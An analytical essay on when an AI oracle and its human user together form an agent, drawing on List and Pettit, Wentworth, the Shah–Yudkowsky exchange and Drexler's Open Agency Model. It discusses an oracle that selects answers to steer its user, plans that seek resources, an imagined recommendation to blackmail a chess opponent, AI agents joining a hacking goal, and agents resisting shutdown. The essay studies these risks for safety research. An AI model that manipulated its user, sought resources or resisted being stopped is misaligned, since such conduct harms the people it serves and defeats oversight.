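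In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group is an agent in its own right. Roughly, it must represent how things are and how it wants them to be, and be able to act on both. It does not need a mind beyond its members' minds, but its views can differ from theirs. Suppose three directors agree to remove a dam if it is unsafe and repairs cost too much. Anna believes both conditions hold, Ben believes only that it is unsafe, and Carla believes only that repairs cost too much. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also opposes removal. To be consistent, the board has to adopt at least one view that most directors reject.

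The bakery was a small group of this kind. The baker and the oracle together consistently pursued profit, although the baker also wanted other things and the oracle did not want profit at all. The pair also passes the causal test for that goal, because if the price of bread had tripled, the oracle would have recommended a bigger oven. The goal came from the wording of the baker's monthly question.

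| Definition | Oracle alone | Person alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pillars | No: it has no lasting goal and can only write answers | Yes, though she may know little | Yes |
| Causal test | No after training; with the training process included, yes, but towards the judge's approval | Yes | Yes, if she reports what has changed |
| Intentional stance | Hardly: the question predicts its answers better than any desire | Yes | Yes, with her goal and the oracle's knowledge |
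| Group agency | Not a group | Not a group | Yes on the basic conditions, though her questions supply the goal |

The pair is an agent by all four definitions, but so was the woman on her own. The oracle changes how much the agent knows and how well it plans.

The pair serves its principal, or at least the goal in her questions, judging by what happens when either member is replaced. If the owner took the woman's place, the campaign would reverse, whereas with another good oracle it would continue. But the people who trained the oracle also have some influence. If the judges in its training disliked lawsuits, every pair using that oracle would sue less often, and no principal would have chosen this. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* compares such biases to those of a friend who would never suggest breaking the law, and treats them as much less worrying than ulterior motives,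 where the adviser shapes the plan to serve a goal of its own.

An outsider may be unable to tell whose goals the pair serves. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A campaign might never sue because the judge dislikes lawsuits, because lawsuits are expected to fail, or because the oracle has a reason to protect the owner.

### Does acting on an answer make the oracle an agent?

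In a forum discussion of Bengio and colleagues' paper proposing the Scientist AI, one reader objected that the system becomes an agent as soon as anybody acts on its advice. Another replied that agency depends on how developers train a model, not on what people do with its answers, and that nobody was proposing to train this one on the results of the experiments it suggested. A third suggested that the model alone might not be an agent but that "the model + the way it is used" might be, which the table also shows.

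One participant thought the original objection made a stronger claim, that either nobody acts on an oracle's answers or the oracle is as much an agent as any other system, and considered this clearly false. Powerful agents are worrying because something has selected their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them. Such outputs must therefore change with what the listener is going to do, whereas an oracle's answers depend on a criterion like truth, which stays the same whatever the listener does.

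The reply works well for a question like "When does the dam's licence expire?", because the date is the same whether the listener wants to renew the licence, oppose it or ignore it. The participant set aside self-fulfilling forecasts, where the true answer depends on how people respond.

"What should I do next?" is harder. Suppose a lawsuit would remove the dam with probability 90% if an experienced lawyer ran it, but only 30% if the woman ran it herself. Negotiating with the owner would work with probability 60%, and a newspaper campaign with probability 50%. Someone with an experienced lawyer should sue, but the woman can't afford one, so she should negotiate. A good answer has to take the listener's abilities and later choices into account, so a criterion that ignores what the listener will do is too strict for advice.

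A weaker version of the reply survives. Two rules could produce the oracle's answer:

$$\text{Advice: } \arg\max_a \Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{she takes step } a)$$

$$\text{Steering: } \arg\max_q \Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{she reads answer } q)$$

Suppose the woman hates the owner so much that she will sue if told to negotiate, though she would follow any other recommendation. The advice rule still yields "negotiate", because that is her best step, so she sues and has a 30% chance. The steering rule yields "go to the newspapers", which gives her a 50% chance. That serves her goal better, but it is a false answer to her question. The steering rule selects words for their effect on her, which is what the participant feared.

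The difference between the rules appears only when she resists. If she follows every recommendation, both yield "negotiate", and nobody could tell from a record of her campaign which one the oracle uses. Which rule an oracle learns depends on what the judge marks. Marking the merit of the recommended step encourages the advice rule, while marking how much good the answer will do, given her likely reaction, encourages steering. A well-meaning judge could easily mark answers the second way.

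Even under the advice rule, the answers push the world towards the goal in the question. One reader gave the example of somebody who asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then puts it in. Another said a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes an agent only because somebody labels its outputs as moves. Ruoss and colleagues trained a grandmaster-strength network that is almost exactly such a program.

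The participant who defended oracles conceded that a scaffold could in principle make one as dangerous as a system trained over long horizons, but argued that systems fall on a scale of how likely they are to be powerful agents. The participant thought a capable system that takes many actions per second for years and learns from a company's share price was almost guaranteed to be one. At the other end of the scale, the participant thought this much less likely for a capable system whose training depends only on its outputs, with feedback that hardly reaches across time.

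Another participant answered that agency is useful, so a less agentic system might need more computing power to be as good at curing cancer as a more agentic one, and the extra power might bring some of the agency back. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect, which would matter a great deal for a myopic oracle that had to match an autonomous agent.

### The danger in the search for plans

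On another argument, it hardly matters who acts. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a partly fictionalised dialogue between the blogger Raemon and John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan that respects them has to meet many extra conditions. This argument doesn't assume an agent, because the danger comes from choosing a plan on the grounds that it works, whoever carries it out.

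Raemon suggests that a careful researcher could read the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. Wentworth answers that the number of plans is exponentially large and most are useless or harmful, whereas people picture an oracle offering a hundred plans, perhaps half of them reasonable.

Suppose one working plan in ten billion is harmless. A person who spent ten minutes on each plan would need about 190,000 years to read ten billion of them. But finding one plan in ten billion takes only about 33 bits of selection, compared with about 7 bits for one in a hundred, and a computer could do that if it had a reliable way to recognise a harmless plan. So if harmless plans are this rare, a person could not find one by reading finished plans, but a search for harmless plans from the start could still work, as long as somebody can specify what harmless means.

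Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the argument proves too much. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs search for winning plans and harm nobody. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer is more like that than like winning at chess.

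Several readers answered that chess is isolated from the rest of the world, that programmers can state its goal exactly, and that a chess program can only output legal moves. One reader imagined an oracle without these limits that has to help somebody beat a grandmaster. It might recommend asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he loses on purpose after realising the player knows about an affair. On this view, tasks become dangerous as they get harder and more connected to the rest of the world. Ngo accepted that a highly agentic and intelligent AI would probably do undesirable things with almost any task. He asked how agentic the first AI able to do each task would be, and hoped that some important tasks would need little agency.

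The dam falls somewhere in the middle of Ngo's list. The campaign involves a regulator, an owner and a whole valley, and the oracle can recommend anything it can put into words, including its own version of the trip to Madrid. But people have removed dams by ordinary means, so many of the plans that work are harmless. The argument is much stronger for goals that nobody has reached by ordinary means, because almost any plan that works would have to be extraordinary.

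Breaking the plan into single answers does not avoid the argument, because the oracle still has to look as far ahead to choose each answer. The person who executes the steps can refuse a step, but she did not choose which plans the search would rank highest.

In a November 2021 email exchange, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much it helps that a human executor can refuse a plan. Shah argued that a stated plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people executing it to realise where it leads, so relying on human executors raises the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly. He thought there was a fair chance that it raises that level enough for people to get the help they need first. Yudkowsky replied that he saw no significant improvement in an AI that only states plans, if those plans are meant to be powerful enough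 in human hands to save the world. He considered an AI useless if its plans were too weak to do harm.

Shah agreed that the frightening part is reasoning that chooses steps for their consequences, and that high-impact plans require it. His summary of Yudkowsky's view also included the claim that such a plan can be dangerous even if no agent wanted its goal. Yudkowsky called that notion confused, and said he would ask anyone fixated on the word "agent" to do without it.

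The two positions conflict most directly over plans that are very powerful but that people can still follow. Yudkowsky's example of a powerful plan is a set of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check. Shah needs examples of plans that are nearly as useful but easier to understand. A dam campaign is easy to understand but would not save the world, so it can't settle their dispute. But Shah's condition often holds for modest goals like the woman's, and she has a real chance of noticing where the plan is leading her.

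### Keeping the goal outside the AI

Shah also answered an economic argument for building AI systems with goals, that people have goals and will want machines that pursue them. He pointed out that this only requires the person and the AI together to pursue a goal. A person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Shah did not claim that this would be safe, since very powerful optimisation over one day could do great harm. He also expected people to leave most decisions to an AI much more intelligent than themselves, in which case the AI could still look mostly goal-directed.

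He suggested another reason to care where the goal comes from. If an assistant pursues X while its user wants X, and switches to Y when the user does, then X was never really its own goal. The assistant has no reason to defend X against the user, while a system with X as its own goal would have one. By this test, the river oracle has no goal of its own, because it helps the woman in the morning and the dam's owner in the afternoon.

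In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work further. Several AI models propose plans for a stated goal, and other models criticise and compare them. People choose a plan with the models' help, and separate systems carry it out in small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines. Others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Most proposals are discarded, as most language model drafts already are. Drexler stresses that he is dividing roles, not ability, so each part could be a very capable model. He thinks this suits large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning from auditing.

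The woman could set up a small version of this by asking three oracles for the next step, asking a fourth to criticise the answers, choosing one answer herself and hiring a biologist to carry it out. This would help most if the oracles came from different developers, since copies of one model may make the same mistakes. It would help less with harmful plans that all the oracles rate highly and none can identify as harmful. Wentworth's argument implies that very ambitious goals will lead to such plans.

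One of Drexler's readers thought that an arrangement that included people would be too slow to stop a hostile AI, and that each part would face strong pressure to seek a larger budget. Another replied that software could do much of the evaluation, with 10 to 20 models answering each question so that they could expose one another's deceptions. This would multiply the computing cost by 10 to 20, which a company might pay if it were held responsible for the AI's mistakes.

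Drexler also claimed that such a system responds to a new goal as readily as to a new prompt, while an agent may defend its old goal. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* disagreed, arguing that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies also have many parts, and their goals can be very hard to change. In the river campaign, the oracle would readily accept a new goal, but the donors, the volunteers and the woman might not.

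### Dangers that change and dangers that stay

The main reason to prefer the pair to an autonomous agent is the risk that an AI will acquire goals by itself. A system trained for long-term results benefits from keeping itself running and gathering resources, and Bengio and colleagues expect such aims to emerge from almost any goal. A myopic oracle gets no reward for doing either between questions. If it acquired an aim anyway, it could pursue that aim only through recommendations that a person reads and carries out, and only her notes would connect one recommendation to the next. This makes an ulterior motive harder to act on but does not rule one out. According to *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, it is conceivable that developers will find it hard to build strong general planning without accidentally including some goal-directed part.

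For the Scientist AI's Predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* puts a formal bound on this risk:

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that do about equally well by the training objective, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity for a large model. The paper argues that $R$ is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is probably small because training contains no signal about the consequences of the Predictor's answers. An oracle trained on a judge's opinion of advice lacks part of this protection,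 because the judge cares about consequences.

The paper states that people can still make an honest Predictor part of an agentic system, but its guarantee covers neither the safety of such systems nor deliberate misuse. These exclusions cover much of what makes the pair dangerous, because the pair takes its goal from a person. In the 2021 exchange, Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI in ways that could destroy the world, and he rejected a summary of his views on which people would use it to save the world but not to destroy it. With a principal like that, the pair is no safer than an autonomous agent with the same goal, except that the person may be slow, clumsy or afraid of prison. An autonomous agent with some values of its own might even refuse, while an oracle that only ever aims at the goal in the question would not.

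The principal need not be a person. Levine cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. An oracle without goals could serve an AI agent like that just as well as it serves the woman. Keeping a person as principal would prevent this, but the oracle cannot easily tell who is typing.

Unforeseen side effects depend more on the plan than on who carries it out. If neither the oracle nor anyone else knows that the mud behind the dam contains arsenic, the river will carry the mud downstream whether a person or a program arranged the removal. The Predictor's guarantee does not cover such honest mistakes either, if they come from too little data or computing power. The pair's advantage is that its steps take weeks, so a neighbour may remember the old tannery upstream before the excavators arrive. An autonomous agent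 would also have to wait for the excavators, so this advantage is small for a dam and much larger for tasks that software can finish overnight.

Resistance to being stopped is harder to compare, because it depends on who is trying to stop the pair. The woman can end the campaign by not asking the next question. The oracle's reward doesn't depend on whether she does, while an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Anyone else who wants to stop her faces a determined person with an expert adviser. If the owner gets a court order against the campaign, she can ask the oracle how to appeal, and if the developer threatens to close her account, she can ask how to keep it open. The pair can then defend itself quite skilfully, even though the oracle has no interest in its own survival. But unlike a software agent that could copy itself onto many computers, she is one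 person whom a court can find.
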